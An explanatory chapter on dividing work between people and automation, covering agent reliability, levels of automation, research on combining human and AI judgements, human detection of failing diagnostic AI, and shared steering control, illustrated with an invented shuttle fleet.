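Saying that a machine can do a task may mean that it has done it once, usually does it, or almost never fails. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, rates AI agents by the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It also reports the length for an 80% success rate, which is much shorter because agents fail more often on longer tasks.

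Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. If *H* is the length it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *L* is

chance of success = *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If *H* is four hours, the agent completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. For a 99% chance of success, the task can be no longer than 240 / 99 ≈ 2.4 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and a real agent's curve may have another shape, but the same agent can seem able to replace a person for half a day or for a couple of minutes, depending on the success rate required.

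The designer should choose the figure according to how much harm an error would do. At 80%, an agent that handles 20 street closures a day gets four wrong. That may be acceptable if an operator checks every proposal, because rejecting a bad one takes a minute, but not if the agent acts alone. A buyer who needs 99% should test at that level instead of extrapolating from a lower one. About 300 trials in a row without a failure would be good evidence of 99% reliability.

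### Can people and machines be compared?

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in lists like Fitts's but objected to using them to compare people with machines. He argued that the comparison requires describing the person in a machine's terms, such as speed or accuracy. Engineers can usually build a machine that fits that description better, so the comparison leads to removing the person. Jordan thought a system needs both because they complement each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse.

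Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if people still outperform machines at something, that only shows psychologists don't yet understand how people do it. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list does include abilities, such as improvising, that nobody can describe mechanically. That reply has weakened with time, because a function that nobody can put into words can now be easy to automate. For example, developers can train a model to recognise faces without describing how people do it.

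Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002, rejecting the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses and that a designer can swap one for the other without changing anything else. Automating a task creates new work and new weaknesses, often ones the designer didn't expect. An autopilot, for example, takes over the steering, but the pilot now has to program it, keep track of what it is doing and stay in practice in case it fails. Dekker and Woods wanted developers to ask how automation can work with people as a team player, instead of asking "who does what".

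De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a general theory. They argue that it explains, simply and across many fields, how designers have already allocated work, because designers mostly automate what machines do better. They agree that it makes a poor design method. It leaves out motivation, fatigue, cost, the organisation and how tasks affect one another. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". De Winter and Dodou also complain that the alternatives don't help a designer decide whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong.

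This defence is little help to a designer, because a theory that describes past choices can't show that those choices were good. Automating whatever is possible would also lead to much the same pattern. But someone still has to decide whether a person or a program closes the street, so Dekker and Woods's question doesn't replace the old one. The procedure above uses both questions, first to assign the functions and then to check what new work the assignment has created.

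The 1951 report also deserves a better reputation than it has. Fitts and his colleagues advised great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. They expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill, and recommended giving people active tasks.

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) offers engineers a different guide, based on the kind of thinking a task needs and how uncertain the situation is. Practised skills, such as holding an altitude, suit automation if the sensors are reliable. Rule-following, such as planning a route, suits a mixture, because the program finds the best route quickly but can't allow for an accident it has no data on. Unfamiliar problems that need knowledge or expertise suit people. When an Airbus lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain chose to land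 on the Hudson River, while the flight computers could trim the aircraft and work out the best gliding speed. Cummings's remarks on computer vision are out of date, but uncertainty is still a reason to be cautious about automating a task.

### Stages and levels

A single function can also be split between a person and a machine. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a function into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. For example, a hospital system might gather a patient's readings and work out a diagnosis automatically, while a doctor chooses the treatment and a pump delivers it.

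For the extent of automation, they used a ten-level scale, which Cummings reproduces:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
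| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes Baum and Laux's gate, where the machine acts only if a person approves, into a switch, where it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The scale lets designers say precisely how two proposals differ, though Cummings says it was never a strict design rule.

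Researchers combine the level and stage of automation into a *degree of automation*, which rises with a higher level or a later stage. It can only rank systems, and it cannot rank every pair. For example, it cannot rank a system that fully automates the analysis against one that partly automates the decision.

### More automation and worse failures

A higher degree of automation usually makes ordinary work better and easier. But people who have done less of the work may cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder.

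The main evidence is a meta-analysis from 2014. It combined 18 studies, each comparing different degrees of automation, according to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, in which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended their result. Because few of the studies reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

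| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The findings on situation awareness and workload varied a good deal between studies.

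The effect was stronger in six studies that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. In those studies, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that people stay prepared to take over when they choose the action themselves. However, the −0.90 appears to be based on only two of the six studies, so it is weak support for an exact boundary between the two kinds of automation.

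The meta-analysis found no middle degree of automation that avoided the trade-off, so the designer has to weigh how often the automation will fail. Suppose letting the routing agent choose detours saves an operator one minute per closure, but when the agent is wrong, an operator who is out of practice takes 50 minutes longer to sort out the result. The higher degree of automation then saves time overall only if the agent is wrong less than about once in 50 closures.

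Most participants in the 18 studies were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator as they worked through realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure didn't appear. Jamieson and Skraaning warn designers not to apply results from simple tasks to complex work.

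Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test the effect properly. A valve in the plant failed while the computer support kept working, so more support could well have helped the crews deal with the valve. The study didn't measure routine performance. The awareness questions were about which plant readings mattered, which an experienced operator may know without knowing their current values. With eight crews per condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how out of touch the automation left them did fit the lumberjack effect.

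The objection about the valve is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect concerns people who lose automation they relied on. But the reply doesn't show that the effect occurs in a real control room, and Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open. Other nuclear research suggests the opposite about awareness. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

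Keeping a simpler aid alongside a more automated one may reduce the harm when the more automated one fails, provided that the simpler aid doesn't fail too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested such a pair in simulated air traffic control, where the simpler aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. When the highlighting also failed, people were worse at noticing that the more automated aid had failed, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention.

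It is even less clear how far any of this applies to language-model agents. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that the classic results come from trained operators doing a limited range of tasks. Generative AI has nearly a billion users, most without such training, who use it for almost anything. The effect could be stronger, weaker or different for them. It is safer to assume that the effect exists, so a person who may have to take over a task should keep making some of the decisions involved.

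### High automation with high human control

On the ten-level scale, the computer gains control only as the person loses it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that human control and computer automation are separate, and that a good design can have a high degree of both. He expects such designs to perform better and leave people with more skill and responsibility.

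Suppose an operator draws a path on the screen around a broken-down van. The shuttle follows the path, keeps its distance from the van and stops if anyone steps out. The operator decides where the shuttle goes but leaves the driving to it. This gives the operator more control over the route than pressing "approve" would, and the shuttle does more of the work than if the operator steered through the video link.

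Shneiderman accepts that some situations need full human control or full computer control, and warns against too much of either. Emergency braking happens too fast for a person to have much control. Attention also limits what an operator can control, since nobody can draw paths for 40 shuttles at once. His argument is about design, so a team that adopts it still has to show that its operators use the control they have.

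"Human-centred" is also too vague to serve as a specification. Kaliardos and Hansman cite ten meanings that Sheridan found for "human-centred automation", and some of them conflict. For instance, reducing variation in what operators do works against giving them more power. A specification should define which decisions the operator makes, at which stage, and how much time they have to make them.

### Allocating the shuttle fleet's work

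Here is a first allocation for the invented fleet. The times are illustrative, and the numbers in brackets are levels on the ten-level scale.

| Function | Time available | Cost of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Who does it | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold lane and speed | 0.1 s | Collision | Only if caught at once | Fixed-rule controller (10) | Maintenance |
| Brake for a person ahead | Under 1 s | Death or injury | No | Learned detector triggers the brakes (7) | Engineers choose the settings; an operator reviews each stop |
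| Stop after a sensor fault | 2 s | Collision if late, delay if needless | A needless stop, yes | Fixed rule (7) | An operator decides whether to restart |
| Help a fallen passenger | Seconds to stop, a minute to respond | Serious injury | No | Learned model stops the shuttle (7); operator does the rest (1) | Talking to the passenger, calling an ambulance |
| Cross a solid line to pass a van | Minutes, since the shuttle can wait | Collision | No | Shuttle suggests a path; operator approves or redraws it (5) | Judging the oncoming traffic |
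| Estimate how long a van will block the street | 2 minutes | A few minutes' delay | Yes | Rule suggests a figure; operator may correct it (4) | Noticing what the rule has no data on |
| Close a street on the route map | Minutes | Delay to as many as 40 shuttles | Yes, slowly | Agent suggests; operator approves (5) | Checking the closure and the detour |
| Even out the gaps between shuttles | Minutes | A few minutes' delay | Yes | Fixed rule (7) | Nothing routine |
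| Return a shuttle to service after a collision | Hours | Another collision | No | Engineer (1) | The whole decision |

The rows look sensible one at a time. To check what they leave for the operators, the designer adds up the requests in a busy hour:

| Request | Number per hour | Minutes each | Operator minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a van | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Estimating a blockage | 20 | 1 | 20 |
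| Closing a street | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Fallen passengers and other calls | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Restarting after a fault | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | | 156 |

Three operators have 180 minutes between them each hour, so they are busy 87% of the time. The other 24 minutes leave 36 seconds an hour to watch each shuttle, compared with 270 seconds if the operators did nothing but watch.

The queue is a bigger problem, because requests arrive at irregular times and pile up even though the operators have some time to spare. The standard formula for three people serving one queue, with random arrivals and widely varying handling times, gives an average wait of 4.1 minutes. A fallen passenger can't wait that long, and answering those calls first would make everyone else wait longer.

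Most of the operators' workload comes from shuttles passing vans. Moving that function from level 5 to level 6 would reduce the workload, but a shuttle would then cross into the oncoming lane whenever the operators were too busy to object. The harm from an error there is serious and permanent, so shuttles should still need an operator's approval to pass.

Instead, one approval could cover every shuttle that reaches the same van in the next ten minutes. If this cuts the 40 requests to 16, the total falls to 108 minutes, the operators are busy 60% of the time and the average wait drops to about 40 seconds. But several shuttles may then follow the same bad path, so each shuttle should still check for oncoming traffic itself, and the approval should lapse if the van moves.

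The designer has to repeat the check whenever the fleet grows. With 50 shuttles and the same three operators, the work rises by a quarter, but the average wait rises from 40 seconds to about 100.

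## Combining a person's judgement with a machine's advice

In several rows of the shuttle fleet's table, a person and a machine judge the same case. For example, a rule estimates how long a van will block the street, and an operator may correct the estimate. An organisation can combine the two judgements in several ways, each with its own requirements.

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
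| Advice first | The person sees the machine's answer, then decides | A person who can tell right advice from wrong |
| Own answer first | The person answers, sees the machine's answer and may change their mind | The same skill, time for an unaided judgement and willingness to change it |
| Averaging | A formula combines two numerical estimates | Errors that differ, and a record of how accurate each party is |
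| Second reader | Person and machine answer separately, and another person settles disagreements | Spare staff who are good at the task unaided |
| Routing | A program sends each case to whichever party is likelier to be right | A sign, visible beforehand, of which party that is |

Most decision aids simply give advice and leave the choice to a person.

### When advice helps

Suppose a program tells operators whether a stopped van has broken down or is only unloading, and is right 90% of the time. Let *a* be the share of right advice that operators accept, and *r* the share of wrong advice that they correct. Together, operators and program are right in this share of cases:

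joint accuracy = 0.90*a* + 0.10*r*

If operators accept 95% of the program's right advice (*a* = 0.95), they lose 4.5 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting the rest. The program is wrong in only 10% of cases, so operators beat it only if they correct more than 45% of its errors. If they correct 30%, joint accuracy is 88.5%, and the company would have done better to use the program alone, which is 90% accurate.

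For a machine that is right in a share *p* of cases, the pair does better than the machine if

*r* > *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)

| Machine's accuracy | *r* needed if *a* = 0.95 | *r* needed if *a* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 99% | Impossible | 0.99 |

The better the machine, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. Including a person may still be worthwhile if some errors are much worse than others. With a 99% accurate machine, an *a* of 0.95 and an *r* of 0.5, the person wrongly rejects 495 pieces of advice in 10,000 cases and corrects 50. Including the person is worthwhile if each correction prevents more than about ten times the harm that a needless rejection causes.

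Measuring *r* takes many cases because wrong advice is rare. A thousand cases with the 90% program include about 100 pieces of wrong advice, enough to estimate *r* to within about 10 percentage points.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer was used. Some people worked unaided. Others saw three possible answers from the model Sonnet, in random order, or worked through the question in parts, with suggested answers from Gemini. The table shows *a* and *r*, calculated by comparing people's answers with those the model gave on its own.

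| How people worked | Model alone | *a* | *r* | People's accuracy | *r* needed to beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 0.76 | 0.37 | 62.5% | 0.45 |
| With three answers from Sonnet | 65.3% | 0.84 | 0.21 | 61.7% | 0.31 |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 0.78 | 0.36 | 62.5% | 0.39 |
| In parts, with Gemini | 63.4% | 0.89 | 0.22 | 64.5% | 0.19 |

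With either kind of help, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They were slightly less accurate with Sonnet's three answers than without help. Gemini's help raised *a* enough to outweigh the fall in *r*, and people beat the model by about one point. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these changes.

### What the experiments found on average

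*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual starting point for the evidence, is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis measures effects using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

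Pairs did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever party was better alone:

| Experiments | *g* compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is estimated from only 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between it and the result for decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each judged the whole case.

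Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with an experiment in which AI systems were right 73% of the time on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time. People and AI together reached 69%, less than the AI alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together reached 90%. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the wrong advice about birds, even if they accepted all the right advice. They think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

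Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on the 171 effects from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

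Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports dividing the task between them before combining their judgements. This is only a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples, but models from different companies can make the same errors.

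Results vary considerably between trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians with the model had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

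In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI assistance improved physicians' diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. A hospital would also need the AI's score when it works alone to know whether the physicians improved on the AI.

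*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people who managed stock with a language model's recommendations scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 that the better of the two scored alone. Both the people and the model also had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program.

### Feedback and explanations

Developers often add an explanation to the advice, hoping that people will notice when the reasoning is wrong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) checks whether participants in the meta-analysis's 74 studies had a chance to learn.

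Participants in a typical study had little chance to learn when to trust the advice, because they had no practice and saw only about 30 cases in a single session. Only 10 of the 74 studies included outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answer after each case. Explanations had a *g* of −0.31 in studies without feedback and +0.30 in studies with it. An explanation may make advice more persuasive without showing whether it deserves trust, but people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors.

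The positive figure comes from 24 effects, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value may be zero. No study varied feedback alone, so the studies that offered it may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, clear feedback. In the shuttle fleet, operators learn within minutes whether a van had broken down, so the company could show them the outcome next to their own answer and the program's.

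### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, despite contrary evidence. An operator shows this bias if they approve a path because the pedestrian detector raised no alarm, even though the camera shows someone stepping off the kerb.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2003 experiment in which physicians read electrocardiograms. Compared with reading unaided, they were more accurate when given right advice and far less accurate when given wrong advice. The paper also cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. That figure includes errors the physicians would have made without the advice, so it doesn't measure how many errors the advice caused.

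People can also reject a machine that is better than they are, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts, for instance of how well business students would do. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

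People can also accept advice and still use it badly. To combine their own view with an AI's prediction, they need to know how much of the same evidence both rely on. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2023 study of radiologists found that they gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

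### Heart-sound advice that got worse

In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice that a program had begun to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the program was 96% accurate, but had edited its advice so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

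Half of the participants saw the advice first. The others classified each sound themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Researchers call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*, and they hoped it would help people catch errors.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block of ten to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the program's 90%, so by the formula they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct advice. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, so accuracy equals *r* and they corrected about 58% of the errors. In every block after the first, they did better than the program but worse than participants had done before seeing its advice.

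Answering before seeing the advice didn't help. In the last block, people who did so were right in 52.08% of cases, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. The first group's unaided answers had stayed about as accurate throughout, so they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The gap of 12.5 points has a standard error of about 7, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence against a large benefit in this setting.

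Only 12.5% of the participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes in the system. Trust in the program fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. People who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the program.

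Feedback may explain the contrast with the forecasting experiments. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors. The heart-sound procedure had no step that revealed the right answer, so a doctor who disagreed with the program couldn't tell which of them was wrong.

The trial has limits as a guide to hospital work. The decline was steep and always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the mismatch. Doctors on a ward would have other information about the patient, but less time. A hospital that relies on doctors to notice a failing program should at least test whether they can, and should itself compare the program's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

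### Keeping the two judgements separate

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by combining the judgements itself, for example by averaging numerical estimates. In the earlier example of blocked streets, one operator had a mean squared error of 64 and the rule had 25. If their errors are unrelated, the plain average of their estimates has a mean squared error of (64 + 25) / 4, or about 22, which is slightly better than the rule alone.

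A weighted average does better than a plain one. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which gives the rule 72% and the operator 28% and lowers the score to 18. Combining the two helps less when they share errors. If the rule's errors varied from case to case and had a correlation of more than about 0.14 with the operator's, the plain average would be worse than the rule alone. A plain average is also worse than the better party alone if the other party's squared error is more than three times as large.

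Yes-or-no answers need a different method. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

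They compared this with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The separate judgements were more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Advice worked poorly because people stuck to their own view. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

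These rates show what the method might do for the program that classifies vans. Suppose operators working alone are right 80% of the time, the program is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 72% of cases, only the operator is right in 8%, and only the program is right in 18%.

| Method | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | | 90% |
| Advice, at the measured rates | 72 + 0.80 × 8 + 0.34 × 18 | 84.5% |
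| Second operator, independent errors | 72 + 0.80 × 8 + 0.80 × 18 | 92.8% |
| Second operator, at the measured rates | 72 + 0.47 × 8 + 0.71 × 18 | 88.5% |

The last row uses the rates at which a second person in the datasets settled disagreements correctly. These people sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI does. Separate judgements can therefore work better than advice but still worse than a good program alone.

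This arrangement takes up a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. With a poor tie-breaker, the results were worse than with ordinary advice, so Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. A weakness of their comparison is that they calculated the results by pairing up answers people had already given. Nobody worked under the arrangement, and staff who know that a colleague will settle disagreements might take less care.

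### Sending each case to one party

Routing avoids needing two judgements of every case, and it could be very accurate. In the example with the vans, a perfect router would be right 98% of the time, because the operator and the program are both wrong in only 2% of cases. Nobody has a perfect router, so designers usually send a person the cases in which the machine's stated confidence is lowest.

Suppose the program passes its least confident 20% of cases to operators, who are right in 80% of them. If the program's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it would have been right in 90% of those cases, so overall accuracy drops from 90% to 88%. If it would have been right in only 60% of them, overall accuracy rises to 94%. But if those cases are also hard for people, and the operators are right in only 55%, overall accuracy falls to 89%. The company therefore has to measure the operators'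 accuracy on the cases that the program would send them.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found both problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They routed each question, on subjects such as reasoning and detecting deception, to either people or GPT-5-mini. Accuracy was 69.3% with routing, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and people were right where it was wrong in only 8.9% of cases. On the questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%.

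Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since a perfect router between people and Sonnet would have reached 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party alone.

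A company may do better to use a feature of the case itself to decide which cases go to operators. For example, if the van classifier is often wrong when rain covers the camera, and operators can see the scene through a second camera, the company can send them every case with a wet lens. It can test that rule on a few hundred past cases before using it.

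## When person and machine act on the same controls

An organisation can average two estimates of how long a van will block a street, because any figure between them is also a reasonable estimate. Averaging two steering commands is riskier, because a path halfway between two safe paths around the van may lead into it.

When a person and a machine steer the same vehicle at the same time, designers mostly combine their commands by blending, force feedback or limiting. In *blending*, software mixes the two commands and sends the result to the vehicle. In *force feedback*, the machine pushes on the wheel or stick, and the person can feel and resist the push. In *limiting*, the person steers freely until the vehicle comes close to a safety boundary, and the machine then changes the person's command just enough to keep the vehicle from crossing it.

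### Blending two commands

Blending usually takes a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − α)*u*ₚ + α*u*ₘ

Here *u*ₚ is the person's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's and *u* is the one that reaches the vehicle. The weight α runs from 0, where the person has all the control, to 1, where the machine does.

Suppose an operator at the control-room desk is driving a shuttle towards a van that has stopped 20 metres ahead in the middle of a wide street. Both vehicles are 2 metres wide, so the shuttle must move at least 2 metres sideways to miss the van. The operator steers 10 degrees to the left and the machine steers 10 degrees to the right. Either command alone would move the shuttle 3.5 metres sideways and clear the van. With α = 0.5, the blended command is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and the shuttle drives straight into the van.

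Changing the weight may not help. With α = 0.7, the shuttle heads 4 degrees to the right, moves only 1.4 metres sideways and still hits the van. It misses only if α is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79, so one party must have at least about four-fifths of the control. This calculation assumes that the shuttle changes direction instantly, but a real shuttle turns gradually, which widens the range of weights that cause a collision.

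The operator and the machine therefore have to choose the same side of the van before the software mixes their commands. If both steer left, one by 8 degrees and the other by 12, any weighted average of their commands gives a path that clears the van. The screen could show the machine's planned path and let the operator choose the side, or the machine could try to infer which side the operator has chosen.

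*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes a common method of sharing controls called "predict-then-blend". The machine treats the person's stick movements as a rough sign of where they want to go, and gives its own command more weight as it becomes more confident about the goal. This lets people finish tasks faster and with less effort, but it depends heavily on the prediction, and most blending rules have no guarantee of stability.

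Changing the weight also changes the process the person is controlling. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the same stick movement has half the effect it had before, and the person has to adapt in the middle of a manoeuvre.

### Estimating what the person wants

A machine can estimate a person's intentions by comparing their behaviour with a set of models. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) prepare the models before the person and machine start work. The simplest model is of a person who acts as though the machine weren't there. A program calculates the machine's best response to that person, then a person's best response to that machine, and so on for a few rounds.

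During the task, the program uses each model to predict how the system will move in the next instant, then compares the predictions with the actual movement. It raises the probability of models that predict well. It gradually gives older errors less weight, so the estimate can keep up with a person who changes their approach.

In the van example, suppose one model predicts that the shuttle will move 0.3 metres left in the next half-second, and another predicts 0.3 metres right. The shuttle moves 0.2 metres left, so the errors are 0.1 and 0.5 metres. If the program weights each model by e^(−error²/0.08), the weights are 0.88 and 0.04, which gives "passing on the left" a probability of about 95%.

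The machine then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the models. In simulations without human participants, this led to a lower cost than acting on only the most likely model or averaging the responses stored for each model. The estimated probabilities also moved closer to the simulated person's actual behaviour.

One of the simulated tasks was to bring a system to rest at a single point, where a calculation based on the person's average expected command works well. With a van in the way, the same calculation could again steer straight at the van, because the average command is straight ahead when the person is equally likely to steer left or right.

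The person may also be doing something that none of the models covers. Suppose the operator moves left to stop beside the van and speak to its driver. The program has models only for passing on the left or the right, and their probabilities must add up to 100%, so it gives 95% to "left" and helps the shuttle past the van. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify behaviour outside its set of models. They warn that a wrong model can make the machine's help mistimed, too strong or contrary to the shared goal. A designer can limit the harm by reducing α whenever every model predicts badly, as they all would once the operator brakes.

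### Pushing on the wheel

Researchers call shared control through force feedback *haptic* shared control, from the Greek word for touch. In a typical steering system, the machine predicts where the car will be in about a second if the steering wheel stays where it is. It compares that position with its target path and pushes the wheel in the direction that would bring the car closer to the path. The driver can go along with the push, hold the wheel still or push back. The steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, so the car follows whatever angle results.

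In a simple picture of this, two springs pull on the wheel, one towards the driver's preferred angle and one towards the machine's. The wheel settles where the pulls balance, at the angle that the blending formula gives with

α = machine's stiffness / (machine's stiffness + person's stiffness)

The driver can therefore change α by tensing or relaxing their arms. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared this way of shifting control with a button the driver pressed and with automation that took over when it anticipated a collision.

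With force feedback, an operator in the vehicle would still have to hold the wheel about 3.7 times as stiffly as the machine, or aim further left, to pass the van on the left while the machine pushes right. But they would feel the disagreement immediately, whereas with blending they would find out only when the shuttle failed to turn.

### What drivers gain and lose

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether force feedback is a good way to introduce automation into cars. Some of their evidence comes from one of their earlier experiments, in which 32 people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h along a single-lane road. Each person drove once without guidance, once with continuous guidance and once with the same guidance at double strength. In two other drives, the guidance acted only when the car was about to stray more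 than half a metre from the lane centre. Near the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning just before a bend.

The table gives averages and includes one of the two systems that acted only beyond half a metre.

| Measure | No guidance | Only beyond 0.5 m | Continuous | Double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre (m) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
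| Largest distance from lane centre (m) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Driver's force on the wheel (newton metres) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Workload, as drivers rated it (%) | 35 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
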